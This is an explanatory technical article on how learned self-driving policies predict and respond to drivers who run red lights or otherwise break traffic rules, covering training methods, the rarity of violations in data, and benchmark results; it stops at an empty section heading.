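# How learned driving policies cope with drivers who break the rules

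## How a self-driving system meets a driver who runs a red light

A self-driving system uses a policy, a function that turns what its sensors observe into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers used to write most of the policy by hand. Increasingly, they train it on recordings of human drivers or on experience in simulated traffic. A learned policy does best in situations that appeared often in its training, and few drivers in ordinary traffic run red lights. But a vehicle on public roads will eventually meet a rule-breaking driver, a road user who does what the traffic rules forbid at that place and time, by intent or by mistake. The policy then usually has a second or two to respond well to a situation for which its training data held few or no examples.

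### Predictor and planner

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules. A perception module detects the objects around the vehicle and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module, or predictor, forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. A planning module, or planner, uses those forecasts to choose a path and speed for the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the policy controls), and a control layer converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. This design lets engineers debug or replace one module without changing the others.

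Other drivers can't be predicted with certainty, so a predictor commonly returns several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a car on a side road might stop at its line or carry on. The planner's choice depends on those probabilities. Davey (2017), in *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*, quotes the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon on a car that might cut into one's lane. Ermon warned that if the true probability is 0.1 and the system estimates it at 0.01, "you might end up making a fatal decision." At that true probability, always predicting "no cut-in" would still be right nine times out of ten.

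The predictor and the planner fit together badly here. Suppose one car in a thousand runs the light, and developers score the predictor by its average forecast error. A predictor that always forecasts a stop scores almost perfectly, but it gives the planner no warning of the car that runs the light. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the general problem that predictors may produce futures that planners cannot use effectively. As part of the remedy, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) recommends passing the uncertainty on with the forecast and calibrating it, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

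End-to-end policies are a more drastic remedy. Developers train the parts together, so an error in the final driving changes the whole network, including any part that does the forecasting. The most extreme of these policies have no forecasting part. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to a driving action. Its output doesn't include a probability that the crossing car will stop.

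Most driving systems called end-to-end keep more structure than a pure end-to-end network, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes the term as overloaded. Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Tesla scrapped its older modular code for an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular code had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". The robotaxi company Waymo uses a design in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes the training signal through all its parts but still represents objects and the road layout explicitly. Waymo (2026) adds that a separate onboard system monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes,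 because people find it hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. Waymo has an interest in saying this, since it competes with companies that favour purer designs, but Elluswamy concedes much the same point in his remark about debugging.

"Predictor" and "planner" are useful names even for a driving policy without separate modules for them, since every policy has to both predict and plan.

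### The example: 40 metres from the junction

For example, an ego vehicle approaches a junction at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) with a green light. It is 40 m from the conflict area, the patch of road where its path crosses that of the side-road traffic. A car on the side road is approaching at 15 m/s. It is 40 m from its stop line and is not braking, although its light is red. If neither vehicle changes speed, the crossing car passes its stop line after 2.7 s and the ego vehicle enters the conflict area after 2.9 s, so they arrive at about the same time.

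The ego vehicle can briefly delay braking. At 14 m/s, it travels 4.2 m during the 0.3 s assumed for the system to react and the brakes to take effect. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 m, for a total stopping distance of 20.5 m. The conflict area is 40 m away, which leaves 19.5 m, or 1.4 s at the current speed. If the vehicle waits longer, braking at 6 m/s² will not stop it before the conflict area.

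By then the crossing car has covered 21 m and is 19 m from its stop line. To stop there, its driver would have to brake at 15² / (2 × 19.1) = 5.9 m/s². That is hard braking, but no harder than the ego vehicle's own, and a driver who looks up late with a foot already on the pedal could do it. In the table, both vehicles travel at constant speed.

| Time | Ego vehicle to conflict area | Ego vehicle's spare distance | Crossing car to stop line | Braking the crossing car needs |
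|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 19.5 m | 40.0 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 0.50 s | 33.0 m | 12.5 m | 32.5 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.00 s | 26.0 m | 5.5 m | 25.0 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 1.39 s | 20.5 m | 0 m | 19.1 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| 1.73 s | 15.8 m | −4.7 m | 14.1 m | 8.0 m/s² |

The last row is based on the assumption that the crossing car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². It becomes physically certain that this car will cross its line only at 1.73 s, a third of a second after the ego vehicle's last chance to stop before the conflict area. An ego vehicle that waited for that certainty and then braked would still enter the conflict area at about 7.5 m/s, when the crossing car was 6 or 7 m past its line. The ego vehicle must therefore act before it is certain whether the other car will stop. Better sensors would not remove this difficulty, because they cannot measure whether a driver will brake in the next half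 second.

The system can only estimate whether the crossing car will stop, and it has to decide whether to brake based on that estimate, which changes with every tenth of a second that the car fails to slow down. The estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data the model has, because the outcome itself varies. Of a hundred drivers who are 19 m from the line at 15 m/s and not yet braking, some will stop and some will not, and a perfect record of past traffic would give only the proportion. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. If the training data included only three such approaches, the model's estimate of the proportion may be badly wrong.

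The line between chance and missing knowledge depends on what the sensors pick up. If a camera shows the crossing driver looking down at a phone, some of what seemed to be chance becomes predictable. The distinction still matters in practice, because a planner can weigh a well-founded probability of one in five against the harm of braking unnecessarily. The same figure is much less useful if a network produced it for a situation unlike any in its training.

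### Training and testing a policy

How a policy learns its estimate depends on how developers trained it. In imitation learning, they train it to reproduce recorded human behaviour. The simplest version uses supervised learning, which adjusts the network until its output in each recorded situation matches what the human driver did. The policy learns human habits at junctions without anyone having to write them down, and in the same proportions as they appear in the recordings.

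The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for good driving. In one form, called self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars. Developers need no recordings and can simulate as much driving as their computers allow. But once the policy has learned to stop at red lights, the other cars stop too, so the training traffic no longer includes the red-light runner in the example unless developers add it back.

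Both methods are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. A policy's own errors can cause this shift. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed that human drivers never strayed far from their path, so their recordings never showed the network how to return to it. Other people can also cause the shift. When the side-road driver fails to brake, the ego vehicle faces an unfamiliar situation even if it has made no errors.

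Finding out how a policy copes requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what happens next. If the ego vehicle brakes at 1.2 s, for example, the gap to the crossing car changes, and so does the view from its cameras. Replaying a recording and comparing the planned path with the human driver's is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react to the policy. Closed-loop tests are difficult to stage with real footage. Waymo (2026) illustrates an alternative with its World Model, which generates simulated camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data. In one example, a vehicle comes the wrong way down the road. The simulation begins with a real event and then switches to generated images, so that the Waymo vehicle can swerve and the scene changes accordingly. This demonstrates the kind of test needed for rule-breaking drivers, but a single evasion is little evidence of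 how often evasion succeeds.

### Three ways in which an expectation fails

A car that does not slow down for a red light is not necessarily driven by someone breaking the rules, and the right response depends on why the expectation that it would slow down was wrong.

A driver running a red light is the simplest case of rule-breaking. The rule still applies and the self-driving car still has priority, but it must estimate how likely the other driver is to stop. Developers can create examples of this violation even if their recordings contain none, because it is easy to describe what failing to stop at a red light looks like.

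Sometimes an authority suspends the usual rule. Suppose a police officer holds back traffic on the main road and waves the side road through. A car on the side road is 40 m from its line, travelling at 15 m/s without braking. It looks like a car about to run a red light, but its driver is obeying the law, and the self-driving car would break the law by proceeding on green. The system's mistake is about which rule applies, so a good estimate of how often people run red lights doesn't help. The system has to recognise the officer and give the officer's signals priority over the traffic light. Ambulances with their sirens on and temporary signs at roadworks raise the same difficulty.

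A self-driving system may also encounter something wholly new, such as a loose trailer rolling down the side road with no vehicle pulling it. If the predictor assigns the trailer to its nearest category, probably "truck", it will keep predicting whether the driver will brake, perhaps with high confidence, even though there is no driver. A warning that the model's categories do not fit would be more useful.

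The three cases can look alike for the first second, which is most of the time available. Braking may be right in all of them, but the vehicle's next step depends on the case. It should drive on once the offender has passed, wait for the officer's signal, or treat its own forecasts as unreliable until the object has gone.

### How often human drivers break the rules

Rule-breaking is too common to treat as a rare event. Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 active licensed drivers in the United States for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*. Some 28% said that in the past 30 days they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, though more than half of those had done it only once. Speeding was more common, with 48% saying they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway and 37% saying they had driven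 10 mph over it on a residential street. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares may well be higher.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counted 39,254 people killed on the roads in 2024. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) reports that 11,288 of them, or 29%, died in speeding-related crashes. A crash counts as speeding-related if police charged a driver with a speeding offence or noted racing, breaking the limit or driving too fast for the conditions, whether or not speed caused the death.

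Red-light running killed 1,086 people and injured more than 135,000 in 2023, according to Hu's *Red light running*, a page of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles whom the red-light runners hit. Verra Mobility's *National Stop on Red Week 2026* cites the institute's figures for 2024: 1,119 deaths, up from 711 in 2014, and more than 141,000 injuries. Verra Mobility sells traffic cameras and has a reason to stress the rise, but the 2024 total is in line with the institute's own number for 2023.

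Wrong-way driving kills fewer people, but the number has grown. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026) reports 520 fatal crashes and 699 deaths in 2023, up from 278 and 373 in 2014. The count leaves out undivided roads, and the federal database behind it records only fatal crashes, so it cannot show how many wrong-way drivers turned round in time. About 70% of the wrong-way drivers had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 g/dL or more, the legal limit in nearly every state, compared with about 5% of the drivers going the right way in the same crashes. A predictor based on how sober drivers react, such as by braking at the sight of headlights, will often be wrong about these wrong-way drivers.

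These totals cannot be added together, since a drunk driver who speeds through a red light may appear in more than one. Total US road deaths are falling. NHTSA projects 36,640 for 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's figure of 16,750 for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles driven.

The survey figure of 28% is misleading for the car in the example, because Zhang and Steinbach asked about lights that had *just* turned red. The crossing car faces a light that has been red long enough for the other road to have a green, and it is still 40 m away. Presumably only a small part of the 28% run a light that late, but Hu notes that violations are more likely to end in a crash the longer the light has been red.

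Roadside counts better show how rarely a single vehicle would witness a violation. Hu cites a 2003 analysis of 19 intersections without cameras in four states, which found 3.2 violations per hour at each, or about one every 19 minutes. The data are old, and other junctions will differ. If the rate holds, a car that spends ten seconds at such a junction has roughly a one in a hundred chance of being there when somebody runs the light. In most of those cases, the offender will have gone through just after the light turned red, well clear of anyone's path.

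## Learning from recorded driving, where violations are rare

Developers train a predictor on recorded traffic by adjusting it to give high probabilities to what the recorded drivers did. Violations are rare and count only in proportion to their number, so training does little to correct even large errors in predicting them.

### What a hundredfold error costs

The usual score for a probability forecast is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. If a car stops, the loss is 0.01 nats for a model that gave the stop a 99% probability and 4.6 nats for one that gave it 1%. Training lowers the average loss over all examples.

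Suppose that one driver in 1,000 runs the light and the model puts the figure at one in 100,000. When a driver does run it, the model's loss is ln(100,000) = 11.5 nats, against ln(1,000) = 6.9 nats for a model with the right figure. But this happens on only one approach in a thousand. On the other 999 the wrong model does very slightly better than the right one, because it was more confident of a stop. Its average extra loss per example is

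0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.0046 − 0.0010 = 0.0036 nats.

For comparison, if half the cars at a fork go left, a model that predicts 54% adds 0.0032 nats per example to its loss, nearly as much as the red-light error does. Developers who watch the average loss therefore see about the same improvement from correcting a four-point error at a fork as from correcting a hundredfold error about red lights, although only the red-light error is likely to kill anyone.

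Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so it is not biased against rare events, and with unlimited data and training the error would disappear. With limited data, the estimate is corrected unevenly. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and if one approach in 1,000 involves a red-light runner, a batch of 256 approaches has a 77% chance of containing none. Each batch without a runner lowers the estimated probability of a violation slightly, and the less common batches that contain one raise it sharply. A data set of 1,000 approaches has a 37% chance of containing no runner, in which case the best-fitting probability is zero.

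Scores based on distance can also hide the problem. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) compares driving policies by displacement error, the distance between the planned and the recorded path. Even on scenes with traffic lights, displacement error did not distinguish the policies' behaviour, whereas measures of rule compliance, such as how far a policy overshot a red light, did. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), Waymo's yearly challenge for simulated traffic added a measure of red-light running only in 2025 and gives it a weight of 0.05 in the overall score.

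### "Red light, therefore stops"

A predictor can get a low average loss by predicting that cars stop whenever the light is red. In the example, this shortcut is harmless at first, when the crossing car needs only gentle braking of 2.8 m/s² to stop. At 1.39 s the car needs 5.9 m/s² and still isn't braking, but a predictor that relies on the colour of the light assigns the same probability to a stop as before.

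A car's motion helps predict whether its driver will stop at a light. Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026), in *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, recorded 449 approaches to changing traffic lights. How hard a driver would have had to brake to stop was the best single predictor of whether the driver stopped. These drivers were deciding how to respond to a changing light, so the relationship may be weaker for someone who hasn't noticed a light that has been red for ten seconds. A prediction model ought to use the required braking anyway, but ordinary training does little to make it do so, since the colour of the light alone gives the right answer 999 times in 1,000.

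The recorded traffic-light colours may be wrong. In *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of 530,000 nine-second scenes, more than 360,000 of which include traffic signals. The signal state was missing or unknown in 71.7% of cases, largely because a car's cameras capture the lights that face it and not those on the side road. According to the recorded colours, somebody ran a red light in 15.7% of the scenes with signals, which is not credible. After Yan and colleagues re-estimated the colours from the movement of the traffic and the combinations of green lights that US signals allow, the share fell to 2.9%.

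Even 2.9% looks high, because the roadside count that Hu cites, 3.2 violations per hour at each junction, would put a violation in about 0.8% of nine-second windows. Some of the remaining cases may therefore also be labelling errors. The repair could also remove real violations, because it treats a car that approaches its stop line quickly without slowing as evidence of a green light. Under the published settings, a single car travelling at 15 m/s within 30 m of its stop line seems to be enough to overrule a recorded red, unless there is stronger evidence that the crossing traffic had the green. If that car did run the red, a model trained on the repaired data would learn its behaviour as lawful driving.

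### Errors that accumulate

Imitation learning has a further problem when it trains the policy that drives the ego vehicle, because each action affects the situations the policy faces next. The best-known analysis, by Ross and Bagnell (2010), concerns behaviour cloning, the simple supervised form of imitation learning.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks the wrong action in a situation the human would have met, and let H be the number of decisions in the drive. If each bad decision adds a penalty of at most 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the human's by up to about εH², but never by more than H. The first mistake can happen at any of the H decisions. It may take the vehicle into a position that the recordings never showed, and in the worst case every later decision is then wrong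 too, adding up to H more bad decisions.

With ten decisions per second and ε at one in 10,000, the bound is 1 bad step for a ten-second drive and 36 for a one-minute drive. If the policy could recover immediately from each mistake, the one-minute drive would have 0.06 bad steps on average. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that nobody can improve the squared term for behaviour cloning in general, but that extra assumptions about the task or a different way of gathering data may reduce it. Real driving usually goes better than the worst case, since a car 20 cm off its line can steer back.

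The main remedies give the policy practice in the situations that its own mistakes create. In DAgger, developers let the policy drive, ask a human expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and train it again with those answers added. If the policy can recover from its mistakes, this can slow the error's growth from H squared towards H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case DAgger cannot do better than behaviour cloning.

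Closed-loop training does not need the expert. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) let the policy drive in simulation while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded driving. The policy receives more reward the more closely its driving resembles the recordings. Because it practises in simulation, it can also learn to recover from difficult situations.

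These methods address the distribution shift that a policy's own errors cause, but do much less about the shift that other people cause, which self-play traffic also leaves largely unaddressed. A human expert can correct the policy's response to a red-light runner only if one appears while the policy is driving, and a reward for resembling recorded traffic does not encourage more violations than the recordings contain.

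A learned traffic model may still produce many violations by accident. *Enactor* (2026) compares learned models of traffic at an intersection where the original data contained no red-light running. A model called IntTrajSim produced 169 violations and Enactor produced 199, although a variant of Enactor produced only 5. The data contained no examples of red-light running to imitate, so these violations were presumably modelling errors. A planner tested in such traffic would meet many red-light runners, but there is little reason to expect them to behave like human ones.

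### Copying the action without its cause

A cloned policy can also fail on its first decision, because recordings show what a driver did but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named this problem and gave the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on this view can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings very well but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so it drives worse than a policy trained without the light in view.

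The crossing car poses the same difficulty. Careful drivers often glance at the side road before driving through a green light, but on nearly every recorded green, the cars there were stopping or standing still. The recordings therefore fit two explanations equally well: the human went because the light was green, or because the light was green and nobody was about to cross. Policies based on these two explanations would behave the same way until a crossing car failed to slow down.

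De Haan and colleagues proposed training one policy that can work with different subsets of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking an expert. This can quickly reveal that a policy relies on the dashboard light, because such a policy fails as soon as it drives. It would not show why the human went on green unless some trials included a car running the red.

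### The curse of rarity

Collecting more recordings helps with these problems, but slowly. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are rare and occur in an environment with so many variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of each road user) that most data contain very little information about them.

Their mathematical version concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's parameters. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of examples. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples add noise to this estimate but contribute nothing on average, and that individual gradients are about as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones. Under these assumptions, if critical events are a share ρ of the examples, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if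 every ordinary example contributed exactly zero. If one driver in 1,000 runs a red light, the variance is at least 1,000 times as large.

Liu and Feng say that the assumption about size holds mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. In the log-loss example, it clearly fails later in training. If the model has learned to give violations a probability of one in 100,000, a violation pushes its estimate about 100,000 times as hard as a stop does. By then the noise from ordinary examples matters much less, and the main problem is the shortage of violations.

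The relative error in an estimated violation rate is about one over the square root of the number of violations observed. To know a rate of one in 1,000 to within about 10%, developers need 100 violations, and so 100,000 recorded approaches. Halving the error takes 400,000 approaches. Even then, the result is only an average over all junctions, while the example requires the rate among drivers who are 19 m from the line at 15 m/s and not braking, perhaps in rain and with a van blocking the view. Each added condition leaves fewer violations from which to estimate the rate.

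Crashes are rarer still. In the preprint of their article, Liu and Feng (2022) write that fatal events occur about once every 100 million miles at human levels of safety. In the published article, they add that the usual techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. Further improvement also becomes harder as a system gets safer, because it encounters fewer dangerous events to learn from.

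Developers can instead raise the share of violations in the training data. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found existing predictors of such events either too cautious or prone to miss them, and proposed training in stages on data with a growing share of critical cases. Raising the share makes a model overestimate how often violations occur unless developers correct for it. If they count every red-light runner a hundred times, one violation in 1,000 approaches becomes about one in 11, and a well-fitted model will expect a violation in 9% of approaches. Dividing its predicted odds by 100 corrects this. But the extra copies add no variety, so a model trained on a hundred copies of each of ten runners has still learned from only ten people. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks,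 can flag scenes with too few examples in the training data, but they cannot show how often those scenes occur.

### What happens to planners in unusual scenes

Planners trained or tuned on ordinary recordings lose much of their performance in unusual scenes. The clearest figures come from nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. Researchers commonly use Val14, a selection of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, most of them routine. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) created interPlan, a set of 80 scenes, by adding obstacles, traffic or new destinations to nuPlan scenes by hand.

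Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that the Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, scores 82.8 out of 100 on Val14 and 25.8 on interPlan. PDM, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, falls from 92.1 to 41.7. The imitation-based planner keeps 31% of its score and the rule-based one 45%.

Rarity in the training data can't explain PDM's fall, because PDM's driving rules do not come from recordings. It follows the centre of its lane, generates 15 candidate speed profiles, predicts that everyone else will keep a constant speed, and picks the candidate that scores best. It cannot change lanes. On interPlan it still avoids collisions in 91% of scenes, but its progress along the route drops from 90 to 45, so it mostly gets stuck behind things. Distelzweig and colleagues list no such breakdown for the Diffusion Planner. They think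 imitation struggles in the unfamiliar states that arise once a policy drives for itself. This is plausible, but the overall score does not establish it.

In their original tests, Hallgarten and colleagues scored planners on each type of scene. The table compares PDM with IDM, a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead, and with DTPP, which tied for the best overall score among the learned planners.

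| Type of scene (ten of each) | PDM | IDM | DTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 48 | 66 | 44 |
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 61 | 40 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 61 | 36 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 61 | 34 |
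| All scenes | 42 | 31 | 25 |

PDM's score of 62 for lane changes overstates its performance, since PDM never reached the target lane and got its points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one.

Only the ten jaywalking scenes in interPlan involve somebody breaking a rule. In these, pedestrians step into the road, for instance at a bus stop, as the ego vehicle approaches. Some lane-change scenes include pushy drivers who react only once the ego vehicle has fully entered their lane, but this is not necessarily an offence. When Hallgarten and colleagues searched Val14 for scenes in which PDM did badly, they found eight in which simulated cars behaved dangerously, for example by running a red light. They classed this behaviour as unrealistic, and interPlan has no such scenes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has since used interPlan's editing tools to build more rare scenes, which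 again include jaywalkers, accident sites and construction zones.

PDM's failures with the jaywalkers come from its short horizon, which Hallgarten and colleagues put at 2 s. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable when the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, PDM swerved around the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped. However, these scores deserve little weight, because PDM-Open, a learned planner that ignores surrounding vehicles, scored 56 with the jaywalkers and beat PDM.

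In the red-light example, PDM's crude forecast would be right because it assumes constant speed, even at a red light. With the 4 s horizon that Distelzweig and colleagues describe, PDM would forecast the conflict from the beginning. With a 2 s horizon, it would do so at about 0.9 s, half a second before the last chance to stop. But it would make the same forecast about every lawful driver who brakes late, so it would often brake for people who were going to stop anyway.

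### Tests with actual violations

Few recent tests measure how well predictors handle violations, and the closest ones have gaps. *TaCarla* (2026), a data set for the CARLA driving simulator, includes a scenario in which a vehicle from the side road runs a red light across the ego vehicle's path. In that scenario, three driving models have average displacement errors of 1.3 to 1.6 m, compared with 1.6 to 3.9 m in a scenario with a parked obstacle. These errors appear to be for the ego vehicle's own path, so they don't show what the models forecast for the offender or whether the ego vehicle would have been hit. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) has the advantage of closed-loop tests and reports success rates for 44 types of scenario. Junctions without signals and yielding to emergency vehicles were among the hardest for most planners. However, each type has five routes, so one failure changes a success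 rate by 20 percentage points.

Demmler, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, tested forecasts on real recordings. They started from the Motion Transformer, which predicts paths by refining 64 typical end points. These end points come from recorded journeys and are chosen without using the map. They replaced them with points that a vehicle could reach legally from its lane, and also tried a mixture of both kinds.

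For vehicles, the legal end points reduced the average error eight seconds ahead from 2.63 m to 2.57 m. The gain came from ordinary driving. When a car's true end point lay within 1 m of a legal route, the new version's error was about 20 cm lower than the original's. Beyond 1.5 m, its error was higher than the original's, and the gap grew with distance. It failed to predict an illegal U-turn and a driver who cut across several lanes into oncoming traffic, both of which the original and the mixed version predicted. The mixed version had the lowest average error, 2.55 m, and did worse than the original only beyond 3 m. Demmler and colleagues accept this weakness because such cases are so rare, and suggest that a separate module could identify illegal manoeuvres.

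The test has no labels for what was legal, so it uses distance from the legal routes instead. These routes allow for speeds up to 15 mph over the limit. A driver who goes straight through a red light stays exactly on a legal route, so the test counts that driver as law-abiding. The error measure also considers only the predicted path closest to the one the driver took, regardless of the probability assigned to it. A predictor that gave the red-light runner's path a probability of 1 in 100,000 could get the same score as one that gave it 1 in 5.

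## Learning in simulated traffic, and what happens when the traffic changes

Self-play needs no recorded traffic, so it isn't limited by how rarely drivers break the rules in recordings. Whether a policy trained this way learns to handle red-light runners depends on whether any simulated drivers run red lights, and on how closely they resemble real drivers who do.

### How self-play works

The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system from Apple, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Instead of camera images, its policy receives numbers that describe the car's own speed and position in its lane, the shape of the nearby road, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, heading, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m. These inputs don't include where the others are going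 or how hard they are braking, and the policy's network has no memory of earlier moments. The policy therefore can't distinguish a crossing car that has just begun to brake from one that hasn't until the braking car slows.

Every 0.3 s the policy chooses one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). In the red-light example, it would make five choices before the last chance to stop. It gains reward for reaching its goals and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, harsh acceleration and poor lane-keeping. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less.

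Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy almost nothing, so GIGAFLOW discards the roughly 80% of simulated steps whose outcomes were close to what the system predicted. This addresses part of the problem that Liu and Feng describe, in which the few informative examples have little effect on training because ordinary ones far outnumber them. Discarding steps can't help with events that never occur in the simulation.

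A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Although the policy was trained without human driving data, it scored 93.8 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. It also beat the specialised planners on two other benchmarks.

### Why copies of one policy agree with each other

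Many traffic conventions would work, and nothing in self-play steers policies toward the one humans use. Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction together. A car earns 1 point if it goes while the other waits, 0.9 if it waits while the other goes, 0.5 if both wait, and −1 if both go and crash. If the other car waits with probability p, going earns 2p − 1 on average and waiting earns 0.9 − 0.4p, so going is better when p is above about 0.79.

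"The car on the left goes first" and "the car on the right goes first" both work if everyone follows the same rule. Once the copies of a policy follow one rule more often than the other, any copy that breaks it crashes more often, and training strengthens the habit. Soon the other car nearly always waits when it should, and the policy learns to go without hesitating. Among drivers who wait only 60% of the time, the same policy would crash in four out of ten of these encounters unless it reacted in time.

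Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They call such conventions "alien".

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a policy that used its own convention for who goes first, one that had almost nothing to do with the traffic rule. The researchers trained the policy by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way, but the reward did not depend on whether the driver gave way there. When the policy drove both cars, they never collided, but the car on the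 main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the order of crossing in only one scene.

Separate training runs of the same system may produce policies that follow different conventions. To check for this, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) pairs policies from independent runs and also tests its policy among replayed human drivers. It reports that its method's gains persist in both tests.

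### GIGAFLOW's varied drivers

GIGAFLOW varies its simulated drivers to try to prevent this kind of mutual dependence. At the start of each episode, every driver gets its own random weights for most parts of the reward. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling but not those of the others, so a single network learns a range of driving styles. Some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers also occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

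The penalty for running a red light ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across these drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deliberately kept red lights to 10 s or less so that drivers who care about the penalty would have no reason to run them. Training discounts a reward by 0.1% for each 0.3 s of delay, so a 10 s wait reduces the value of a later reward by about 3%. As a rough estimate, drivers with one goal left, worth 1 point, gain by running the light only if their penalty is below about 0.03. This applies to about 3% of drivers, or more if several goals remain.

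Most of these drivers lose reward in a crash, so they have reason to run the light only when there is a gap. The side-road driver in the example, however, has noticed neither the light nor the ego vehicle. To behave like that, a GIGAFLOW driver would need a very low red-light penalty and would also have to be temporarily unable to see other cars or lose almost no reward in a crash. Such combinations are rare, but they should still come up many times in 1.6 billion km.

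In the most quoted result, the trained policy drives more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents in traffic made up entirely of its own copies, all set to drive safely. For this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed the random traffic-light timings and the noise in the vehicles' movements. The result shows only that careful copies of the policy almost never hit each other. They mention for reference that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but those drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry.

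The policy's results among other kinds of driver are more informative. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, most of the surrounding cars used IDM, the simple car-following formula. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or 0.4%, and its developers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. On Val14 it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from sensor noise or faulty starting positions, four from simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other cars that disobeyed traffic lights.

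Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute most of these failures to limitations of the benchmarks. The two traffic-light cases are the most interesting of the fifteen for a study of rule-breaking. Even if the other car was at fault, earlier braking might have prevented the crash.

### BehaviorBench: the same policy in different traffic

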